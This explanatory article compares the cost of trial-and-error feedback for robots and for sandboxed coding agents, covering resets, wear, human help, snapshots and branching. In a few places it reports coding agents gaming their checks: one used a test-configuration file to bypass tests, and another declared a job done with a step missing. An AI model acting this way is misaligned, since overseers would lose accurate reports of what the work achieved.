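# How the cost of feedback differs between digital agent tasks and robotics

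## What is feedback, and what does it cost?

In machine learning, feedback is information about how well an attempt at a task went. Engineers use it to improve a system or to measure its performance. Systems that learn by trial and error need a great deal of feedback because they find out which actions work mainly by trying them. Each trial uses resources such as time, electricity or a person's attention, and some trials break parts. These costs depend heavily on where the trial happens. An engineer can run a thousand copies of a program at once and then delete the results, which is impossible with a robot arm.

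The difference affects how fast AI improves at different kinds of work. Educating Silicon's *Where is the world rich in feedback?* argues that progress now depends on a signal that separates good results from bad ones, and is likely to be fastest where that signal comes quickly and cheaply. Games were the first area with this kind of signal, starting with the backgammon program TD-Gammon in 1992.

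### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions more likely when they led to a higher score. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out its parts. An agent observes its surroundings. A policy, the learned rule that picks the next action (usually a neural network), chooses what to do, the surroundings change, and the agent observes them again. At some point the run ends and another begins from a new starting state. One such run is an attempt; researchers also call it an episode, a rollout or a trajectory. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

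V = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ],

where each r is the reward at one step. Many tasks give a single reward at the very end, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and V is then simply the probability that an attempt succeeds.

Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) describe a small robot task of this sort in *Practice Is Not Free*. A six-motor arm, which they assembled from printed parts, picks up a cube from a marked square on a table and puts it in a tray. Each attempt can last up to 800 control steps, or about 48 seconds. The verifier is the program or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Here it is a program that checks camera images, and it had to be corrected for three problems before it was reliable. The camera's angle could make a cube resting in the tray appear to lie outside it. A cube in mid-air could appear to lie inside the tray, so the program now waits for the cube to hold still for 15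 frames. The arm also hid the tray at the moment of release.

The digital counterpart is an agent that repairs a fault in a program. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trains agents on such repairs. Each task comes with a written report of the fault, the faulty code and tests. The agent runs commands and edits files in a sandbox, a computer environment isolated so that the agent's actions affect nothing outside it. When the agent stops, the training system extracts its changes, applies them to a clean copy of the code in a second sandbox and runs the tests there, which serve as the verifier. In the version of the task that *What Broke & Why* (2026) covers, the score is 1 if the whole test suite passes and 0 otherwise, so an agent that fixes most of the fault gets the same score as one that does nothing. This verifier can go wrong too. Yan and colleagues found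 two tasks in which an empty repair passed, and an earlier agent had used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests.

Amazon's system turns verdicts into learning by comparison. It runs several attempts at the same task, then makes the actions in the better-scoring attempts more likely and those in the worse-scoring ones less likely. If every attempt in the group fails, none beats the average and the group teaches nothing. Rare successes are therefore expensive. A policy that succeeds once in a hundred tries needs a hundred attempts, on average, to produce its first success, and at 48 seconds each that is eighty minutes of moving a cube. (Telrandhe and Sharma's own policies did not learn from the trials. They had learned beforehand from recorded human demonstrations, and the verdicts only measured them. An attempt costs the same either way.)

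### Starting again

Between attempts, a person or machine has to reset the task to a chosen starting or intermediate state so that the system can try again. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm uses one policy to place a cube in a tray and another to carry it back to the table, so each policy resets the task for the other. A person steps in when the cube ends up out of reach. Details of the starting state matter. The placing policy failed all five attempts when each began wherever the arm had last stopped, because every demonstration had begun from one fixed pose. Returning the arm to that pose between attempts fixed the problem.

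In software, a reset can mean deleting the sandbox and creating another. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, uses a new sandbox for every attempt. Engineers can also take a snapshot, a saved copy of a computer's full state, partway through the work. In *Returning to Development States* (2026), an agent can continue where another left off, with the same files, installed software, running processes and databases. *SPROUT* (2026) uses saved states to resume failed attempts from the middle without repeating earlier steps. Engineers can also start several independent copies from one snapshot, which is called forking, but they can't fork the state of a physical robot, such as a gripper that has half closed on a slipping cube.

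Roboticists instead have simulators, programs that imitate how some part of the world responds to actions. Nan Jiang's *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* distinguishes two uses that people often confuse. In the first, engineers train the final policy in a simulator that closely matches the real system, then move the policy to that system. In the second, they use a rougher simulator to debug the training method before real trials begin, and discard the policy it produces. A simulator of the first kind is only useful if the policy still works well on the real system. The loss in performance after the move is called the sim-to-real gap.

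Program repair mostly avoids that gap, since a copied program is as real as the original, but the conditions it runs under still matter a little. Yan and colleagues ran 500 reference repairs under several sets of conditions, and the verdict changed for 15 of them, 11 when the sandbox had no outgoing network connection. Other digital tasks run on live systems, which are real services or machines, such as public websites, that other people use and the trainer cannot copy or restore. *Agents are Robots Too* (Hu, 2025) compares the two situations to a car in a driving game, which vanishes when the session ends, and a car on a road, which still exists afterwards.

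The horizon of a task is how long it runs, in steps or in time, before anyone can judge the result. It is under a minute for the cube and hours at least for a small firm's tax return.

### Five costs

Telrandhe and Sharma keep a ledger with three entries for every attempt: the time it took (t), the total distance the joints travelled, as a stand-in for wear (d), and the number of times a person had to intervene (h). They propose that a robot choose what to practise next by weighing the expected gain in skill, G, against all three:

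G − (λ₁t + λ₂d + λ₃h).

The weights λ express how much the operator would give to save a second, a degree of joint travel or an interruption. They leave out the money spent on machines and the harm done by failures, which a general account must include. Adding machines is the obvious remedy, but it affects these five costs differently.

Wall-clock time is the time that passes in the world, regardless of how many machines are working. A hundred robot arms can produce a hundred results in the 48 seconds that one arm may need for one. Adding arms therefore shortens the wait for a large batch, but each attempt takes just as long. According to *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (2019), one of the field's basic difficulties is that a physical robot cannot act faster than real time, and the only way around this is to use more robots, which need more maintenance.

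Running attempts in parallel saves time, but the price per attempt stays roughly the same, because a hundred machines for an hour cost about as much as one machine for a hundred hours. Sometimes the price goes up. In one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, keeping sandboxes running in advance cut the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but reserved about two and a half times as much processor time for sandboxes. Their three pairs of runs did not establish that training became faster once it was under way.

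When each attempt needs a person nearby, the human attention required grows with the number of attempts. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "human bottleneck" because supervisors tire, react late and cost money, which limits how long and how widely robots can train. Program repair also needs people to write the fault reports and tests, but they do that work before training starts, and every later attempt reuses it.

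Using more robots spreads the wear among them but doesn't reduce the total. Wear also makes feedback less reliable, because a robot's properties drift as its parts age or warm up, so earlier results came from a slightly different machine. Software attempts cause no comparable wear, and every copy of a program is identical.

More attempts by an unskilled policy mean more failures that can cause harm, and adding machines only makes them happen sooner. A robot can break itself or whatever it touches. According to the 2019 survey, this is the main reason a person usually has to watch it. Software agents also do damaging things, but any damage confined to a sandbox disappears when the sandbox is deleted. *What Broke & Why* warns that an agent free to issue commands will try dangerous ones, and recommends a filter as well as a sandbox with no internet access.

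Adding machines mainly shortens the wait for feedback on a batch of attempts. The other costs grow with the number of attempts, and reducing them requires changing the set-up, such as by using an automatic verifier instead of a person.

### Price and delay

"Expensive feedback" can mean that an attempt has a high price or a long delay. The price is everything spent on the attempt, and the delay is the wall-clock time before its result arrives. An agent that emails a supplier on Monday and gets a reply on Thursday has spent almost nothing but waited three days. A drone that flies into a wall gets its result immediately but may be damaged. The 2019 survey cites a project that collected more than 11,500 such crashes to teach a drone to avoid them.

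Amazon's figures for one training system show a low price alongside long delays. Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost between 1.7% and 4.0% as much as the graphics processors that run and train the model, yet waiting for training data took up 65–78% of each learning step. Creating sandboxes was a small part of this. In the steps that the team traced, getting the agent a sandbox accounted for at most 0.9% of the time, while running the tests accounted for 8–11% with one test suite and 38% with two. *LEGO-RL* shows a similar pattern. The agent's own work takes up most of an attempt, while set-up and checking add little on average, though occasionally a lot. Delay also adds to the price, because graphics processors cost money even while idle.

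Delay matters most when attempts have to build on one another. Suppose an attempt lasts T hours and each round of attempts starts from the policy that the previous round improved. Then k rounds take at least k × T hours, however many machines are used. In a day, a 48-second task allows at most 1,800 rounds, and a two-hour task at most twelve. Amazon's system loosens this limit by updating the model from finished attempts while others are still running, but it can't score the newest policy until an attempt with that policy has ended.

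### The question

Long digital tasks may face the same slow feedback as robotics. As tasks lengthen from minutes to days, feedback arrives later, and running more copies does not shorten the wait, because each copy of a two-day task also takes two days. The learner gets few rounds of feedback and perhaps one bit of information at the end of each attempt. If slow feedback is what held robots back, long digital work should advance at about the same pace. Dwarkesh Patel made the central part of this argument on the site of his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He expected longer tasks to slow the progress of agents that operate computers, because they must work for hours before getting any feedback. He did not compare them with robots there.

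Delays in robotics, on the other hand, have physical causes. Arms can only move so fast, gears wear, and someone has to pick the cube up off the floor. A sandbox has none of these problems, however long the task, and the trainer can still copy, save and fork it. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that both trial-and-error learning and failure are much cheaper in text than on robots. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy likens software agents to self-driving cars, but even he grants that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical. Much of the disagreement is about which of the costs was holding robotics back.

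It may instead have been a shortage of training data, which Patel and Inference Magazine both also blame. There is no record of people using computers on the scale of the text that trained language models, and robots have no large and varied dataset either. Data and feedback are hard to separate, because a policy pretrained on more data succeeds more often. A policy that succeeds half the time needs two attempts, on average, for its first success, while one that succeeds one time in a hundred needs a hundred. Before there were large language models to build on, Karpathy worked at OpenAI on an agent that operated web pages by keyboard and mouse. Although the task was entirely digital, he thinks the project came too early, because an agent that begins by clicking at random almost never earns a reward to learn from.

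## What does one attempt cost a real robot?

Telrandhe and Sharma record the time, joint travel and human interventions for each attempt, whereas researchers who study what a robot should practise usually just count attempts, as if all were equally demanding. The pair's software calculates joint travel by adding up the changes in every joint's angle from one control step to the next, ignoring direction. An arm that swings out and back therefore has a large total even though it ends where it began.

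A scheduler is the program that chooses what the robot tries next. Telrandhe and Sharma want it to maximise the expected gain in skill minus the weighted cost, added up over all attempts. If every weight is zero, the scheduler maximises only the expected gain in skill. While the arm's policies stay fixed, a success counts as a gain of 1 and a failure as 0.

### One arm and one cube

In a ten-minute pilot session, the arm made 11 attempts, and a person had to step in once. Six attempts succeeded, taking 18 to 40 seconds each. The five failures averaged 48 seconds, the longest the system allows, and took up 242 of the 434 seconds in which a policy was moving the arm. The last two attempts both failed when the gripper hovered a centimetre or two above the cube, too high to grasp it. Because the scheduler followed a fixed rule of placing a cube that lay on the table and retrieving one that lay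 in the tray, it would have repeated the same failure indefinitely, using the full time limit on each attempt.

One fix is to ask a person for help after two failures in a row. In October 2026, Telrandhe and Sharma compared this retry limit with the original rule over 51 minutes of robot time.

| | Original rule | Retry limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 3 | 2 |
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 | 21 of 32 |
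| Share of policy running time lost to failures | 27% | 36% |
| Robot time per success | 50 s | 57 s |
| Joint travel per success | 7,690° | 8,326° |
| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |

Results were worse on every measure with the retry limit, but the study is far too small to show that the limit was the cause. The gap in success rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and a single 130-second repair accounts for more than half of the human time under the retry limit.

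The log is more useful as a record of how the robot's time was spent. Under either rule, about a quarter of it went on returning the arm to its starting pose and waiting for the camera program, which every attempt requires whether it succeeds or not. Asking for help saved no robot time, and there was no sign that failures came in streaks. Placing attempts made right after a failed one succeeded 8 times out of 13, close to the overall rate of 28 out of 47. Telrandhe and Sharma also replayed a cost-aware rule on the log, and it would not have triggered a request for help at any of its ten decision points. They have not yet run that rule on the arm.

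If the original rule's rates held, a thousand attempts would take eleven hours, need a person's help about a hundred times and turn the joints through six million degrees, or about 17,000 full turns. These figures come from one hobby-grade arm and one small object. Telrandhe and Sharma have not yet compared joint travel with motor current or temperature, which would show how well joint travel tracks wear.

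### Putting the scene back

Before a robot can try again, someone or something has to reset the scene by picking up the cube, unfolding the shirt or emptying the coffee cup, and this can be as hard as the task itself. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) argues that stopping data collection while the robot waits for a person is often a bigger problem than collecting data slowly. The robot also can't undo some of the changes it makes. A person can return a cube that has fallen off the table, but nobody can restore a glass that the robot broke while learning to clean it.

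Robot-learning projects of the 2010s often chose tasks that were easy to reset. Several large robot-arm data collections in that decade focused on grasping objects from a bin, which is close to ideal because the arm can drop whatever it picked up and try again. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that even with such tasks, people had to step in when the robot or its surroundings broke.

Their own remedy is to train two policies together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to return to a typical starting state, earning more reward the closer it gets. The reset policy also provides a brake. Before each forward action, the system estimates how much reset reward the robot could still earn afterwards, and it cancels the action if

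Q_reset(s, a) < Q_min,

where s is the current state, a is the proposed action and Q_min is a threshold that the engineers choose. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, Q_reset is simply the probability that the robot can still get back. After cancelling an action, the system hands control to the reset policy. A person steps in only when that policy has failed a set number of times.

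Eysenbach and colleagues tested this in simulation. On a puck-pushing task, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned as much reward, although it learned somewhat more slowly. For a running robot that could fall off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many manual resets and ended with a higher reward, partly because the robot spent less time stuck in hopeless states. Resets mattered even where nothing irreversible could happen. A simulated robot learning to catch a ball in a cup without a reset policy kept the ball there after the first catch, so it got no more practice at catching.

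The brake depends on estimates that are poorest early in training, when the forward policy is also most erratic. On real hardware, people therefore still have to deal with the dangerous states it misses. A higher threshold prevents more of these states, but if it is set too high, it also stops the robot from exploring.

A simpler arrangement is to pair tasks that undo each other, such as placing and retrieving the cube. Telrandhe and Sharma took the idea from Gupta and colleagues, who trained a dexterous robot hand this way for more than 60 hours without human resets. Someone still has to find such a pair and teach the robot both tasks. The cube tasks took 43 demonstrations of placing and 76 of retrieving, including 25 retrievals that began from states where retrieval had failed. A person still had to step in when the arm knocked the cube out of reach, and under the retry limit this took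 up 7.1 of the 10.4 seconds of human time per success.

A second robot can do the resetting instead and protect the first robot as well. In *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi et al., 2025), a robot arm holds up a small humanoid by four elastic ropes while it walks on a treadmill. The arm gives way to horizontal movements, so the humanoid can stumble without being yanked back. If the humanoid's torso tips too far or the force sensor registers a hard pull, the arm lifts the humanoid and the attempt starts again. The treadmill matches the humanoid's pace, so the treadmill's speed also supplies the reward, which would otherwise be hard to measure.

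The humanoid began with a policy trained in simulation, and practice adjusted only a small set of numbers that tune this policy to the physical robot. Twenty minutes of real practice doubled its walking speed. The results depended heavily on how much the arm helped. In the main experiment, the arm came down by two centimetres during training, gradually carrying less of the weight. When it stayed high, the humanoid came to rely on the support and did badly once the arm was lower. When it started low, the humanoid fell often and learned more slowly. People have to design and tune the schedule for lowering the arm for each task, and the lab needs a second, stronger robot.

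### Wear and danger

An untrained policy explores by moving the robot more or less at random. One command may send a joint forward and the next may send it back, or a leg may slam into the floor. Gears and printed parts absorb the shocks, and a motor that pushes against something immovable heats up. None of this harms a simulated robot, so a learning method that works well in simulation can badly damage a real one.

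Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built the four-legged robot in *The Open Ant* to survive such treatment. It weighs 1.2 kilograms, and its parts cost about $2,200. During development, the feet wore through, a hip cover fractured, leg housings cracked and plastic gears wore down. The team added rubbery "socks" to the feet, reinforced the printed parts and fitted heat sinks to the motors. It also chose motors that were large for the robot's size. It estimates that a knee needs about 0.66 newton-metres of torque when two legs carry the weight, and that the motor can sustain 0.82.

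A $500 version lacks that margin. Its knees need about 0.54 newton-metres, but its motors can sustain only 0.28, so they run beyond their rating whenever the robot walks. In a stress test where a heavy load held the joints still, one motor reached its 72 °C limit and shut down after about half an hour. Lupu and colleagues trained the cheaper version to walk, but they warn that it is more prone to wear and overheating.

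The researchers changed the training as well as the hardware. One of their two learning algorithms normally begins with 5,000 random steps, but they cut this to 2,000, or about four minutes, partly to reduce the risk of damage. The robot earns reward for moving in a given direction, and that direction reverses when the robot leaves a circle 30 centimetres in radius, so nobody has to carry it back to the start.

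In each of five 80-minute trials with the simpler algorithm, the robot learned to walk at two to four centimetres a second within about an hour. One leg broke during these trials and took less than ten minutes to repair. The other algorithm needed more interventions because the robot moved around more and its legs caught in the power and data cables.

As the ant practised, holes also opened in its feet and fine dust from the wooden floor built up underneath them, changing their grip. Lupu and colleagues note that such effects are hard to predict or simulate.

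Engineers can prevent some damage by limiting how far and how fast a robot moves. In experiments on inserting plugs, hanging up objects and opening a drawer, Liu et al. capped each step at 5 millimetres along each axis on one arm and 1 centimetre on the other. During plug insertion, the gripper could move only 3 centimetres to either side and turn by about half a degree. A robot confined like this can't hit much, but it also can't discover a solution outside the limits or learn to recover from a position it never reaches. The ant, for example, can keep walking after it rolls onto its back, but only if its knees can use their full range of 70 degrees in each direction. For one algorithm, the team restricted them to a 20-degree range.

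Using a small robot is another form of protection. Hu and colleagues chose a humanoid 56 centimetres tall and weighing 3.4 kilograms, partly so that it could practise unattended without damaging itself or its surroundings. The energy of a fall grows with both weight and height, so a 70-kilogram humanoid 1.7 metres tall would hit the floor with roughly sixty times as much energy. Their supporting arm, which can carry 5 kilograms, could not hold it up. They suggest an industrial arm or a crane for larger robots but have not tested either. Results from small, light robots therefore probably understate the consequences of failure for a full-sized one.

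### Practising with corrections

People can also make practice more productive by taking over when an attempt goes wrong. This keeps the robot out of trouble and shows it successful movements that it might not find alone, but someone has to watch constantly. Liu et al. built AutoSERL to make these corrections automatically, using a single recorded demonstration.

As an attempt proceeds, AutoSERL moves a window along the recorded path. If the gripper strays more than two centimetres from the nearest point in the window, the system steers it back to the path, unless that would mean returning to an earlier part of it. If the gripper gets stuck near the object for 20 steps, the system moves it to a safe point and replays the part of the demonstration that makes contact. Once the policy completes an attempt with fewer than ten corrections, the system turns them off permanently so that the policy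 can improve on the demonstration. In one test, Liu et al. deliberately recorded an inefficient plug insertion of 99 steps, and the trained policy inserted the plug in 54.

On five of six tasks, AutoSERL reached 50 successes out of 50 at least as quickly as a method that used human corrections and began with 20 demonstrations. Hanging a spoon took 35 minutes of training instead of 70, but inserting a USB plug took 8 minutes instead of 6. A person still had to mark attempts as successes or failures, and one demonstration is little help with kinds of failure it does not cover.

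Longer and more varied tasks still involve much more human help. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) had robots practise making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, and then on demonstrations of each task, so practice started from a policy that often succeeded.

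In each round of practice, the robots make several hundred attempts, and people judge whether each one succeeded. Every step subtracts 1 point and a failed attempt carries a large extra penalty, so the policy is rewarded for speed as well as success. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain before success. Actions that leave the robot sufficiently better off than predicted get a "positive" label, and the rest get a "negative" one. The policy then trains on both kinds, and when the robot goes back to work, the system prompts the policy for positive actions.

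The value function helps because a mistake may have no visible effect until much later. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert the coffee holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle.

In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong. Training automatically labels the expert's movements as positive. Amin and colleagues found that these corrections help fix large mistakes and reach solutions the robot would not find by itself. They are less suited to making the robot faster and more consistent, because people cannot always step in at the right moment or move perfectly, and taking over disrupts the attempt. The robot needs to practice unaided for that. On a laundry task, leaving out the unaided attempts made the final policy worse.

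For folding T-shirts and shorts, four robots shared 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no corrections. Throughput, the number of successes per hour, rose by 50%. Box assembly took more practice. Each round used 600 unaided attempts and another 360 with corrections. At up to ten minutes per attempt, one round could take 160 hours of robot time. Throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second.

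Practice more than doubled throughput on espresso and on a more varied laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. Amin and colleagues measured most of these gains in the same settings where the robots had practised, so the gains are weaker evidence of how well the skills would carry over to a new kitchen or factory.

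These results needed only hundreds of attempts per round because of the earlier demonstrations, which themselves took a great deal of human time. Starting with a capable policy can also reduce the random movements a robot makes during practice. In another of its methods, Physical Intelligence has the learner adjust the movement that a pretrained model proposes, and penalises it for straying far from that proposal without good reason. In the π∗0.6 experiments, people still had to judge attempts, step in when things went wrong and reset the scene.

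## How is a digital task put back to an earlier state, and what does learning gain?

People had to reset the scene between the robot's attempts to make espresso. In software, a program can reset the task by copying data, as easily in the middle of an attempt as at the end.

### Files and running programs

A sandbox's state consists of the files on disk and the contents of memory. The files include the code, the installed packages and the agent's edits. Memory holds what the running programs are using, such as loaded data, results of earlier commands and a list of open files. Restarting the sandbox keeps the files but clears the memory.

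*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains why a reset has to return files and memory to the same moment. Suppose an agent edits a file at step 12 and a running program loads the new version. If the trainer then returns only the files to step 10, the program keeps using text that is no longer on the disk. If the trainer returns only the memory, the program goes back to its state before the edit, but the disk still holds the edited file. Either way, the agent continues from a mixture of two moments that no ordinary attempt would reach, so the final verdict is poor evidence about its actions.

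An incomplete save can also lose work. *Returning to Development States* describes a repair task in which some of the progress was stored in a database outside the project's code. When new agents started from a snapshot of the whole machine, four out of five finished the task. The fifth also had the database but declared the job done with a step missing. None of the five agents that started from only the saved code changes finished, and starting from scratch was no better. The researchers designed the task to show this difference, and one of them works for Daytona, which supplies such sandboxes.

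Saving only the files is enough to restore a task if the agent's actions follow strict rules. *TenonAgent* (2026) requires each action to run as a new process and end completely before the save. Later actions can't rely on a background program, an open connection or anything left in memory, and all lasting changes must go into designated folders. If an agent breaks these rules, for example by starting a server that it needs later, the system keeps the sandbox running instead of rebuilding it from files. *SPROUT* bans background processes, so nothing the agent started is still running when its turn ends. Saving then takes few resources, but the agent gets no practice at work that depends on a program it has left running.

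The trainer also has to restore the agent's record of the attempt. A language model works from the text of the conversation so far, including its commands and their output. If the trainer returns the sandbox to step 10 but leaves the conversation at step 12, the model will be working from a record of edits that no longer exist. *SPROUT* therefore stores each copy of the disk with the matching text. *Belayer* (2026), which recovers training attempts after a machine fails, likewise treats a state as recoverable only once it has saved the text, files and running programs from the same point between actions.

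### Replay, snapshots and copy-on-write

The simplest way to return a digital task to an earlier state is to restart it and repeat the recorded actions. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) does this for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, two text-based game worlds whose engines have no general way to save a position. Replay works only if the same action always has the same effect and the trainer can reset anything outside the game. Longer attempts also take longer to replay.

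Dong and colleagues timed this approach on agents that repair programs by tree search, in which the agent tries a change, returns to an earlier point and tries another. Each return took 14.2 seconds on average. Repeating the actions took 51% of that time, restarting the agent's program and reloading its search indexes took 45%, and copying the files took 4%.

A whole-machine snapshot can return a task to an earlier state without repeating the steps that led there. The sandbox runs in a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a separate computer, and the snapshot records its disk and memory together. After a restore, every program continues from the instruction it had reached. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training language models, prepares the sandbox for each task once, takes a snapshot, and resumes that snapshot in seconds for every attempt.

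A reset that takes seconds is acceptable once per attempt, but the delays add up when an agent returns to an earlier state after every few actions. Dong and colleagues measured two snapshot systems. On average, E2B took 1.07 seconds to save a state and 0.42 seconds to restore it, while CubeSandbox took 0.84 and 0.64 seconds. Both systems save only the memory that has changed, but they still have to pause a whole virtual machine and, after a restore, wait for the agent's program inside it to respond.

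Very little changes between steps. In these searches, a step altered 12.2% of the program's memory on average and about 0.005% of the files. Copy-on-write takes advantage of this. When the system saves a state, it marks the data as protected and lets the saved state and the running programs share it, without copying anything at first. When a program tries to change a block of that data, typically 4 kilobytes, the system makes a private copy of the block for the program to change. Any number of saved states can share unchanged blocks.

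DeltaBox saves and restores both parts of the state, files and memory. It keeps the files in a stack of layers and writes changes only to the top one. To save, it freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. To go back, it switches to the older stack. For memory, it uses fork, an operating-system command that creates a second process sharing the first one's memory, with each piece copied only when one of them changes it. DeltaBox freezes the second process as a template and forks a new process from it each time the agent returns to that point. It saves only between actions, when no file is half written, and lets the restored process continue only once the files are also in place.

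DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds to save a state, but it does this while the agent is waiting for the language model's next output, so saving adds no delay. Restoring a state takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. Each search returned to an earlier state about 28 times. At the average speeds, those returns would take six and a half minutes per search with copying and replay, and a twentieth of a second with DeltaBox. When Dong and colleagues replayed twelve recorded searches from start to finish, handling state took 1–2% of the total time with DeltaBox, compared with 39–51% with E2B and CubeSandbox. Because the agent's choices were fixed in advance, these tests could not show whether it would have solved more tasks with DeltaBox.

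Fast restores use up memory. Without clean-up, DeltaBox's memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 saves, so it discards templates that have gone unused and keeps a copy on disk, from which a restore takes 9.29 milliseconds. Fork copies only one thread, or strand of work, of the program that calls it, so a program that relies on its other threads can crash or freeze. DeltaBox uses the disk copy for such programs.

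*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by running the sandbox on a substitute for the operating system's core that is itself an ordinary program. Because this program keeps track of every process, thread and open file, it can copy all of them at once. The team tested it on Innovus, a commercial chip-design program that holds gigabytes of design data in memory. The usual way to get a second working session is to save the design, start another copy of Innovus and load the file. For one design, this took 86.5 seconds, compared with 1.03 seconds using TimeTravelContainer. After each had done some work, six sessions used 12.2 gigabytes of memory instead of 27.9.

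How much an agent gains depends on how long its tool takes to start. With a second program, which checks chip layouts for errors, ten rounds of checking the largest design took 2.5 hours instead of 23.7, because the system no longer had to relaunch the program and prepare its working data for every candidate repair. On small designs, the work was only about twice as fast. In the Innovus project, calculating the wiring takes most of the time, so faster copying would currently save little time overall. These times don't include the time the language model takes to run.

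### When is a reset exact?

A reset is exact if every possible outcome is as likely afterwards as it was from the original state. The actual outcome may still differ, since a language model can give different answers to the same text. The training method in *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that resets are exact in this sense.

In some digital tasks, a text record is the whole state. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, study teams of language-model agents. One agent might write a plan and another carry it out. Each agent's input consists of the task, earlier messages and fixed instructions, all of which are in the record. To return to the fourth message, the trainer deletes all later messages and lets the team continue.

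Such a reset can be exact even when the task involves randomness, provided that the random parts are drawn afresh from the same distribution. The trainer then needs more continuations to get a reliable average. Hidden state can make the reset inexact, because it affects what happens next but is neither included in the record nor drawn afresh. Chen and colleagues recommend assuming that a system has hidden state unless someone can show otherwise.

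Hidden state is easy to overlook, even in a game. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) lists what its resets must save. For Atari games, this includes the game's state and the recent screen images the agent uses to judge movement. For a simulated robot hand, it includes the positions and speeds of the joints, a marker for whether contact with the target surface has occurred, and the random seed that sets where the object and target are. Without the seed, the hand could return to its old position with the target somewhere else.

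Practical systems restore only part of a task's state. DeltaBox restores the running program and the files of the project under repair, but all branches of a search share the operating system's core and the machine's other files. Neither DeltaBox nor *Belayer* can undo changes an agent has made to an outside service. If a leftover file makes two continuations from the "same" state end differently, training will wrongly attribute the difference to the agent's actions.

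### A ten-step task

Suppose a task has ten steps with four options at each, and only one option is right. If the learner finds out only at the end whether it succeeded, it may have to try all 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. If it finds out after each step whether its choice was right, it can solve the steps one at a time, with at most four tries per step, or 40 in total.

Without snapshots, those tries get longer as the learner advances. A try at step seven begins by repeating the six steps already solved, so it takes seven steps. The total is at most

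4 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 220 steps.

If the learner saves a snapshot after each solved step, every try takes one step and the total is 40.

Snapshots also help when the learner gets no feedback until the end. It can explore the sequences as a tree and take each branch only once, instead of repeating shared beginnings. This takes 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ steps in total.

| Most steps needed | Starting over each time | Returning to snapshots |
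|---|---|---|
| Verdict only at the end | 10,485,760 | 1,398,100 |
| Signal after each step | 220 | 40 |

The signal reduces the number of steps by a factor of more than 34,000, while snapshots reduce it by a factor of only five to eight. Snapshots can also help create a signal, because a trainer can run several continuations from one state and count how many succeed. This fails when successes are too rare, as they are early in this task if the learner chooses at random.

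Snapshots matter more when repeating a solved step can fail by chance. Suppose each repeated step fails one time in ten. To get back to step ten, the learner must repeat nine steps without a failure, which happens 39% of the time, so it needs 2.6 runs on average. Getting back to step fifty would take about 175 runs. With a snapshot, the learner can return to either step in one restore, however long or unpredictable the path was.

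Go-Explore, an algorithm by Ecoffet and colleagues, keeps an archive of promising states, returns to one of them and explores from there. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) reports that Go-Explore beat the best agents trained without resets by a wide margin on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires systematic exploration.

### Choosing where to return

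*Returning to Development States* applied Go-Explore's approach to coding agents and found that it did worse than starting over. The experiment ran each of five medium-difficulty tasks five times, with a budget per run of one million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Up to three fresh attempts solved the task in 17 of the 25 runs, while one attempt followed by up to two continuations from its snapshots solved it in 6.

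The restores worked, but the continuations often ran out of tokens because the original attempt had already used part of the budget. Some snapshots contained a plausible but wrong repair, and the next agent kept building on it. The new agent also inherited the machine without what the old agent had found out about it. One new agent used about 190,000 tokens, largely to work this out again, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000. The system also chose snapshots by signs of activity, such as edited files and completed tests, which were poor measures of progress.

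*SPROUT* addresses the last two problems. It restores the agent's conversation along with the files. After a failed attempt, the same model reads which tests failed, chooses a point to return to and writes the first action of the new branch. On DeepSWE, a set of long coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 46.9% of tasks with one attempt each and 82.3% when it could add branches after a failure. With each model tested, branching solved more tasks than four independent attempts, using about a third to a half as many tokens. The comparison favours branching, though, because the model is not shown which tests failed when it makes independent attempts.

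Branching also helped in training, where the finished model has to work without those hints. Across three sets of coding tasks, a model trained with branches scored 13.9 points higher on average than one trained on independent attempts, and each training step took 39.5% less time. Part of the score gap arose because training on independent attempts made the model worse on two of the three sets.

### What a shared beginning saves

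Several attempts can also branch from one beginning before anyone knows whether it leads to success. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, give a simple formula for the saving. Let P be the cost of the shared beginning, C the cost of each continuation and K the number of attempts. Running every attempt from the start costs K(P + C), while branching costs P + KC. With a beginning of 100 steps, continuations of 20 steps and eight attempts,

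8 × (100 + 20) = 960 steps, against 100 + 8 × 20 = 260 steps.

This is an upper limit, since it doesn't count saving and restoring. The eight attempts also vary less than independent ones, and all eight fail if their shared beginning contains a fatal mistake.
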